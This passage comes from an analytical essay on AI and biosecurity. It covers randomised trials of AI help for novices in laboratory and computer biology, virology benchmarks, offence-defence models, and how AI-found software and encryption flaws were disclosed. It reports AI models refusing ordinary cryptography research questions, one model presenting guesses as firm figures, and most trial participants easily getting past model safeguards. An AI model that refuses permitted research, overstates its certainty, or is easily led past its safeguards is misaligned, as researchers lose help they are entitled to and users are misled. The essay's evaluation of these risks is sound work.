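In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a rule for settling the bet, based on one from the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if two of 11 listed public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. In December 2024 Ridley, a science writer who favours the leak theory and is friends with both men, reported in The Spectator that none had done so and that he expected none to. Pinker (2024) was already referring to "my winning the bet" in *Betting men*, a letter to the magazine. He did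 win under the agreed rule, but he said that this did not settle the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at 60 per cent, which means he thought Rees was slightly more likely than not to have been right.

COVID's origin is still disputed. In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group report their June 2025 finding that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

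The bet matters less to the question of malice than its fame suggests, because it covered accidents as well as attacks. Even proof of a lab leak would have been no evidence of how many people want mass harm. If the bet had covered only bioterror, Pinker would have won it in January 2021 without dispute.

### How much the quiet years prove

Pinker also argued that when an extreme event has never happened, the odds are against it. That is true, but a short record can't rule out a risk that most people would consider far too high. If the chance of a catastrophic biological attack were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of fifty years passing without one. Over a century, at least one attack would be more likely than not.

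Failed attempts are better evidence about will, because a person who fails has still tried, but they are also rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. If thousands of people badly wanted to start a plague, there would probably have been more groups like Aum. But Batalis added that with so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. Someone who has no idea how to make a weapon may never form the wish to use one, or may buy a gun instead, so the small number of attempts may be partly due to a lack of skill.

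If attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants them and the weapons suit almost nobody's purposes, help from AI should change little. If they are rare because the few people who want them lack the skill, the past is a poor guide to a time when a model can help. The War on the Rocks article takes the second view and says the knowledge barrier has collapsed since 2022. That goes too far, because much besides a lack of knowledge stopped Aum. But the cases do show determined people failing for lack of skill, so a lack of willing attackers can't alone explain why attacks are rare.

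Denmark's 2026 assessment of biological threats, its first since 2020, falls between these views. According to Sørensen, the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness judged that AI gives people without a professional background only a limited advantage, because they can't check its mistakes, but gives competent people a significant one, above all in developing new weapons. It concluded that the risk increasingly depends more on intention and less on technology and access. It estimated that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. On this view, protection is weakening fastest against misuse by people who already have a laboratory and have mostly had good reasons not to misuse it.

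Sørensen worries that those reasons could weaken as well. If AI replaced many researchers, some would have the training but no career to lose. She thinks they would be more likely to join an existing group than to act alone. Islamic State has already tried to recruit scientists from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium. Sørensen calls her scenario conjecture, and AI models cannot yet replace a research team. If it happened, AI would increase both the number of skilled people willing to attack and their chance of success.

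## What trials show about AI help with laboratory biology

Lack of skill held back Aum Shinrikyo and delayed the Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, so it matters a great deal whether an AI model can teach people laboratory work. By early 2025 models could already answer questions about it very well. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But nobody knew whether such a model would help a beginner much at a laboratory bench. In February 2026 two research teams published trials with novices, and their results appear to conflict. AI made little measurable difference to novices working in a laboratory but a large difference to those working at a computer.

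### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and assign them at random to two groups. One group gets an AI model, and the other, the control group, usually gets only the internet. Random assignment should spread able and diligent people roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. Careful researchers also publish in advance which outcome they will count, so that they can't pick a flattering one afterwards, and they don't let the people judging the results know who had the AI.

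This design leaves out most of what an attack involves. The participants are paid volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone, and they work openly with harmless materials bought for them. A trial therefore tests only the skills its designers chose. It can't show whether a malicious person would get hold of equipment, keep the work secret or persist after a year of failures. Trials are also slow, and AI companies have usually released better models by the time researchers publish one.

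### 153 novices in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About half were studying biological subjects.

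Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Growing the cells, assembling the DNA, and producing the virus made up the core workflow, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no method. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

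Seventy-six people had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups.

Five of the 76 people with the internet alone completed the core workflow (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

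The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and met the standard (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks and in two ways, which made it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by luck.

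### What nine successes can and cannot show

The confidence interval is more informative than the P value because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the core workflow, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. At the top of that range, about 17 novices in 100 would have finished with AI, against six or seven without it. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it can't show whether AI had no effect or doubled a novice's chance of finishing.

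The comparison depends on the nine people who finished. If three more members of the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1 per cent, more than a third higher than the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, or about 14 and 31 people. The experts and practised forecasters they surveyed expected 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and about a 73 per cent chance if AI tripled them.

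The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed 21 of them. These are not 21 separate findings, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. The results still most likely reflect a modest benefit from AI.

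The benefit from AI may not have been larger partly because video teaches some laboratory skills better than text. A video can more easily show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more successful at growing cells, so lack of effort with the tool doesn't explain the result well.

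The nine people who completed all three core tasks did so without a teacher, and five of them also worked without AI, so people don't always need years beside an expert to gain the tacit knowledge for this kind of work. But the researchers helped by supplying a fully equipped laboratory, simplifying some of the work and setting the tasks separately, so nobody had to plan and carry out a whole project.

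Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a biology exercise, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. Researchers can learn from ten people how beginners use a model at the bench and what goes wrong in running such a study, but ten is far too few to measure uplift. For example, if four out of five people succeeded with AI and one out of five without it, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

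### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give reasons to doubt the natural reading of the Active Site result, which is that the models knew enough but the novices lacked the manual skill. The researchers and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

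In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them before doing any laboratory work. They could do this entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor technique had stopped the other 44. A closer analysis found that many had requested a mixture of right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent, which is about twice the 21 per cent that the original count implied.

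Some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill were therefore due to bad advice. The result may not hold for newer models, which may not repeat the older models' errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. However, 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed at the bench. Those 29 may also have been the most able, so the rest might have failed even with perfect advice.

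In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, object to treating all laboratory skill as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the skills that people can learn quickly.

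The trial supports part of this argument. Hong and colleagues had expected people without a mentor to struggle to grow cells, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. But 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core workflow, even with everything provided. The most important part of the argument is the claim that basic skills are enough for a dangerous result, and a trial with harmless materials can't test that.

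### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

The second trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave novices eight sets of problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"), with no laboratory work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, with a scientific or technical background and some programming experience, attempted longer tasks, usually one each. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours. Participants could consult several models and compare the models' answers.

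Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the gain in accuracy, which rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. The improvement is large, but novices using AI were still wrong more than four times out of five.

Experts had also attempted four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On the human pathogen set, for instance, the novices scored 41.3 per cent and the experts 31 per cent. The experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5 per cent to the novices' 25.3. The comparison may favour the novices slightly, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

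The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49.2 per cent, nearly twice what the novices scored with its help. The novices had no reliable way of knowing when to trust the AI, which limits how much a beginner can gain from it, at least until people learn to use it better.

One set showed no benefit from AI. On a long virology design task, the internet group scored 58.2 per cent and the AI group 53.4 per cent. The researchers had given every participant the key paper, which they think made the task one of reading information rather than finding it. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this result, so it deserves less weight than the others. Still, it fits the idea that AI helps most when a beginner doesn't know where to look.

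Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some may have had trouble and not mentioned it, but the models of 2025 evidently posed few obstacles for most people.

### Why both results can be right

Both trials used models from about the middle of 2025, so better AI can't explain the difference. Differences between the control groups explain some of it. In the laboratory, 55 per cent of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells. On the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the question sets in Zhang's trial, people with only the internet scored 5.1 per cent, so AI had far more room to help.

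Success in the laboratory also depends on carrying out the plan, which a written test does not require. If AI raised a novice's chance of making a sound plan from 20 to 60 per cent but left the chance of carrying it out at 10 per cent, the overall chance of success would rise from 2 to 6 per cent. In groups of 75, that would mean one or two successes without AI and four or five with it, a difference that a trial could easily fail to detect. In the real trial, the models' plans for the DNA task were also often wrong.

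*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. None of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study touched any equipment, so their suggestion that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge goes beyond their evidence. They do call AI's effect in physical laboratories an urgent open question.

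### The Virology Capabilities Test

AI companies and researchers often cite the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to create, because it asks about practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. Each question comes with several statements, and a person or model must identify every correct one, with no marks for a partly right answer. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, so the 5.1 per cent that novices scored with only the internet is not much better than guessing. The strict marking also explains why experts score so low.

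| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% |
| Expert virologists without AI | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI models | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone (April 2026) | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone (September 2026) | 58% |

The figures for novices come from Zhang and colleagues. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Section 2*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's system cards. The last figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because in 2026 Anthropic changed how it runs the test. That change raised one model's score from 56 to 59 per cent, which is more than the difference between the last two rows.

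Models passed the experts' average score some time ago, so a further rise of a few points is a poor measure of danger. In the Active Site trial, models that had already beaten most experts at virology troubleshooting didn't get beginners through the core workflow. Test questions also tend to be tidier than real laboratory work. OpenAI made this criticism of existing benchmarks in November 2026, when it introduced a set of 100 tasks based on raw data from everyday experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A model that handles those well would be more useful to everyone in the laboratory, including novices.

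### Whether trained people gain more

Many people think novices are the wrong group to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI help than complete beginners, because someone with a degree in biology can ask a precise question and notice an answer that makes no sense. Denmark's assessment of biological threats uses much the same reasoning.

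Whether a trial finds that novices or trained biologists gain more from AI can depend on whether it compares ratios or percentage points. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult project from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and a trained biologist's from 20 to 30 per cent. The novice's chance rises fivefold and the biologist's by only half, but the biologist gains ten percentage points and the novice only 0.4. Which group adds more to the risk also depends on how many people in each would attempt an attack.

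AI companies study both groups. Their early trials with novices were very small, some with eight to ten participants. In a more recent trial, participants wrote virology protocols with help from different Anthropic models, and graders counted the critical failures. According to *Section 2*, people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants using the newer Opus model did worse than those using the older one, so a difference of one failure may be mostly noise, and the improvement with Mythos Preview is only suggestive.

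Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to work with a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that had its safeguards removed and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which stands for information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic also tested AI help on a defensive problem. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a response to an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three did not. The plant disease specialists' plans scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others, and the best plan by a non-specialist beat one of the specialists' plans on every measure. So AI seems to help scientists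 work in neighbouring fields. That could be very useful for defence, but it also means that people without training in a dangerous subject may now be able to work on it.

These exercises are weaker evidence than a controlled trial because all five teams had AI, so nobody knows how the generalists would have done without it. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. During the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

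The exercises are more useful for showing where the models fail. Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans, readily revised them when challenged, and sometimes presented guesses as firm figures. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. This directly supports the view that users' training makes AI more useful to them. When the company's own science fellows, who have technical backgrounds, tried to plan a catastrophic misuse, reviewers judged the plans only marginally feasible.

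The Active Site data weakly suggest otherwise. When growing cells, participants with more biology experience did not benefit significantly more from AI than others did. But all the participants were beginners at lab work, so their range of experience was narrow, and the researchers could examine this only for one of the easier tasks.

The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on another set of 16-hour exercises, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with the slightly older Opus 5.5. But no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best came from a team of experts in those viruses. The model seems to have saved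 people a lot of time without giving them plans that would work.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this small improvement is unlikely to have made the model dangerous. But he expects somebody to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that exercises like these will reveal it beforehand. This worry seems fair because a 16-hour exercise can't show what a patient team might learn in a year about using a model.

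### What each side can claim

People who think that knowledge is not the main hazard can point to the best controlled evidence available. About 95 per cent of beginners given the strongest models of mid-2025, a free laboratory and 156 hours did not complete the core workflow, and AI did not measurably change that. These results make Howard's advice to guard laboratories and materials look sensible. But they do not show that AI is no help. The data are compatible with a doubling of success, and the most likely estimate is a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as suggesting a positive trend.

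People who worry that AI could enable a few individuals to do great harm can fairly claim that written expertise is no longer scarce, since models beat specialists on hard questions and novices who use them can gain much of that advantage. Some of the failures in the laboratory also came from errors that newer models no longer make. But no trial has shown a novice with AI making a weapon or coming close to it. Amodei said that models were approaching the point where they could guide an untrained graduate through the whole process. That remains a forecast, and the one large laboratory trial gives it little support.

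Both claims are weakened by the age of the evidence. The strongest models that most participants used came out before July 2025, and several generations have followed. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still looking to future trials to show whether better models produce greater uplift. Until then, companies have to decide how to treat their models without knowing the answer. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and treats it as if it could. Anthropic does the same in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It concludes in both cards that the models can't yet replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

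Automation may eventually make the manual part easier too. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Someone using such a laboratory would need much less practical skill. But people still have to build AutoDNA, prepare its chemicals and deal with some breakdowns, and its developers demonstrated it only on DNA and RNA, without living cells or animals. Turner notes that the developers' paper doesn't measure how much AutoDNA would help a novice.

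Even if AI greatly improved novices' laboratory work, the overall risk would rise by less, because an attack requires more than laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial makes a fivefold effect on the core workflow unlikely for the models it tested, but no published trial of similar size rules it out for current models.

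## Whether new knowledge helps attackers or defenders more

Trials with novices can show how much a tool helps someone learning an attacker's skills. Whether everyone else ends up less safe also depends on how much the same knowledge helps defenders. Scholars of war call this the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. People often misjudge it. In 1914, European generals expected attackers to win quickly, but machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders the advantage for most of the war.

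### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Military writers have often described the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio of spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, then $6 million should overcome $2 million. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. One of its examples is the search for software flaws that attackers can exploit because the software's makers don't know about them.

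Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, both at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the expected number that the attacker can use is:

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column shows the result if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find.

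| Flaws each side finds | Attacker can use, if defenders repair all they find | Attacker can use, if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders each find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so a better search tool helps attackers. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, attackers have fewer and fewer that only they know about, and further searching helps defenders. If AI makes both sides better at searching, the model therefore gives a dangerous period followed by a safer one, provided that defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Defenders also do better if everyone's tools tend to find the same flaws. But if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find, as in the last column, there is no safer period, because more searching by both sides always helps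 attackers.

The safer period also depends on whether defenders can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and the ship fires two at every missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so an attack with four missiles hits the ship once and an attack with forty hits it ten times, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors.

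They left pathogens to future work, but the same reasoning gives some guidance. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, and nobody could prepare a vaccine for every pathogen somebody might design. Masks and clean air come closer to the complete coverage that eventually favours defenders.

### When publishing helps defenders

A second model deals with publication. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for months, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security: attackers would build such a model anyway, and defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own copy to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these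 arguments often hold for software flaws but that nobody should assume they hold for other kinds of knowledge. Their framework reduces to four questions:

1. Would attackers soon get the knowledge without publication?
2. Could they use it if they had it?
3. Does it let defenders build something effective that they couldn't have built otherwise?
4. How quickly and cheaply can that defence reach everyone who needs it?

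Publication is safest when attackers would have the knowledge anyway or couldn't use it, and when it leads to a defence that spreads fast. Publishing blueprints for uranium centrifuges in the 1960s would have met neither condition, because they would have helped a country build a bomb but wouldn't have helped anyone build better shelters.

Publishing a discovery most helps attackers who could use it but couldn't have made it themselves. A powerful intelligence agency may already know it, and a novice may not be able to follow it. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers with a risky paper to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. They tell researchers to ignore the common excuse that a rival group would soon publish the same thing, since every group could offer it. Their framework leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper that slightly helps attackers may still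 be worth publishing.

### Why security researchers publish flaws

In the 1990s, people who found a flaw in a program often reported it privately to the company that made it, which often did nothing. Researchers began to publish flaws to force companies to act. The usual compromise now is to tell the company first and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days.

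The checklist mostly supports this practice. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and the company can send it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers would probably have found many of these flaws anyway, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. This last point is less certain. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, and Garfinkel and Dafoe write that the most sophisticated study of the question supports him, though not conclusively. If he is right, the case for disclosure depends on how fast people install the repair.

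Many people don't install security patches. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and Britain's National Audit Office estimated that the health service had to cancel 19,000 appointments. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so it can leave anyone who doesn't install it worse off. This matters most for hospital equipment and power plants, whose operators may be unable to switch a machine off to update it.

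Secrecy had not protected those computers either. According to Microsoft, the attackers used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks other countries' codes and protects America's. The agency had known about the flaw and kept it secret for its own use. The American government has a process for deciding when to reveal such flaws, but Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this process favours secrecy.

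Security flaws are harder to fix in locks than in software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing weaknesses was customary in his field, but the only complete fix for this one was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building.

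### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave access, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

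By restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers, Anthropic tried to create what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. It expected similar abilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to use them first. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Checking flaws, telling the right people and repairing them had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

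Attackers can still use any of the ten thousand flaws that have been found but not repaired. The project has therefore moved large companies towards the bottom of the table above, where the result depends almost entirely on how much they repair. A large company can assign hundreds of engineers to the backlog, but volunteers maintain much of the free software these companies rely on, and faster reports don't give the volunteers more time for repairs.

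The choice of partners is also open to criticism. A water company or a small country's health service uses the same kinds of software as the partners and needs to defend itself just as much, but it had to wait for others to act. Konwinski's complaint that a handful of private companies decide who may work with the best systems applies here. Anthropic chose the partners, reported the results and stood to gain from the publicity. Still, these are arguments for a wider and more independently chosen list. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders, with thousands of flaws still unrepaired.

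The checklist supports a restriction of this kind only while attackers lack a comparable model and defenders are making repairs. Once attackers can find the same flaws with another model, keeping this one from smaller defenders only puts those defenders at a disadvantage.

### One attack published and another withheld

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that no one can solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of the problems in use today, so the American standards agency, NIST, has adopted "post-quantum" replacements. Several of these rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November and December 2026, AI companies disclosed two sets of discoveries about encryption and treated them in opposite ways.

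Anthropic published the first set after an unreleased model found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The company showed the attack to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. Their review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), explains that the attack matters because of how the computation it needs grows with the size of the problem. As a simplified example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes *n* to the power log₂ *n*. If designers raise *n* from 256 to 1,024, the old attack goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, but the new one goes only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. Making the problem larger would then add much less protection than designers had expected.

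The real attack would take far more computation than this example. It would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer against even the weakest versions of the current standards. Older attacks would need fewer, though they are also impractical. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack, and advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards, at the highest security level they can support, and to combine methods that rely on different mathematics. This was an easy case on the checklist because attackers can't use the result and defenders can use it now to choose safer designs.

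The second set concerned encryption already in use. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of it, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of classified networks to switch to post-quantum methods at once. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice work (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

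Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

If two companies could find such weaknesses within months of each other, others probably can too, so secrecy is unlikely to last. But defenders don't need to know how the attack works. Replacement standards already exist, and engineers can install them knowing only that the old ones are unsafe. Withholding the details of the attack is therefore much easier to justify here than it would be for a flaw nobody yet knows how to fix.

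The replacement is spreading unevenly. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates will get the rest without doing anything. But an American order signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Updates also cannot protect messages that adversaries have already copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

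Secrecy also caused problems. Soghoian complained that officials wouldn't name the affected methods, which left everyone else to work from hints, and he feared that a rushed change would bring down important systems. The secrecy was also incomplete. The programmer Filippo Valsorda noticed which methods the NSA wanted operators to remove and inferred which widely used family of encryption might be weak. Bostrom had warned in 2011 that learning where to look can be hazardous in itself, and it is hard to tell millions of engineers what to replace without also telling attackers where to look.

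*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing an attack but opposes slowing down research. Goldwasser, a cryptographer, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but she gives a standard reason in the field, which is that people trust a system because many experts have tried and failed to break it. The Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their work on breaking codes, and the agency then rejected the suggestion that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). However, *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), a cryptographer's protest from 8 December, says AI models had begun to refuse colleagues' ordinary research questions, including some that the same models would have answered a few weeks before.

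Goldwasser's distinction is a good one. Keeping one attack secret while people change their encryption does defenders little harm, but refusing to help academics test the new standards could harm them a great deal, because those academics are among the people most likely to find any weakness before an attacker does. For the same reason, CIRG asked AI companies to share their failed attempts, including which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them.

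### Why biology may favour the attacker

A software patch copies itself as easily as a computer worm does. In biology only the attacker has this advantage, because vaccines don't spread by themselves the way contagious pathogens do.

The coronavirus pandemic shows how long it can take to deploy a defence after designing it. Scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and within two days the American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine. Britain and America began vaccinating the general public only in December, after more than 1.5 million recorded deaths worldwide. Deutsch may be right that open societies learn faster than their enemies, but they also need time to test and manufacture what they design, which in this case took most of a year.

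Some diseases have no good defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine after four decades of research. Publishing how to make such a virus would help attackers but do little to help defenders develop protection against it.

Publishing the coronavirus genome was right. The virus was already spreading, so keeping the genome secret could not have kept the virus from anyone, and publishing it let laboratories everywhere make tests and vaccines. Knowledge about a pathogen that is already infecting people is much safer to share than knowledge of how to make a new one.

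### The H5N1 papers

The best-known dispute about publishing in biology concerned the more dangerous kind of knowledge. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air survived, so it was probably less deadly than some headlines suggested.

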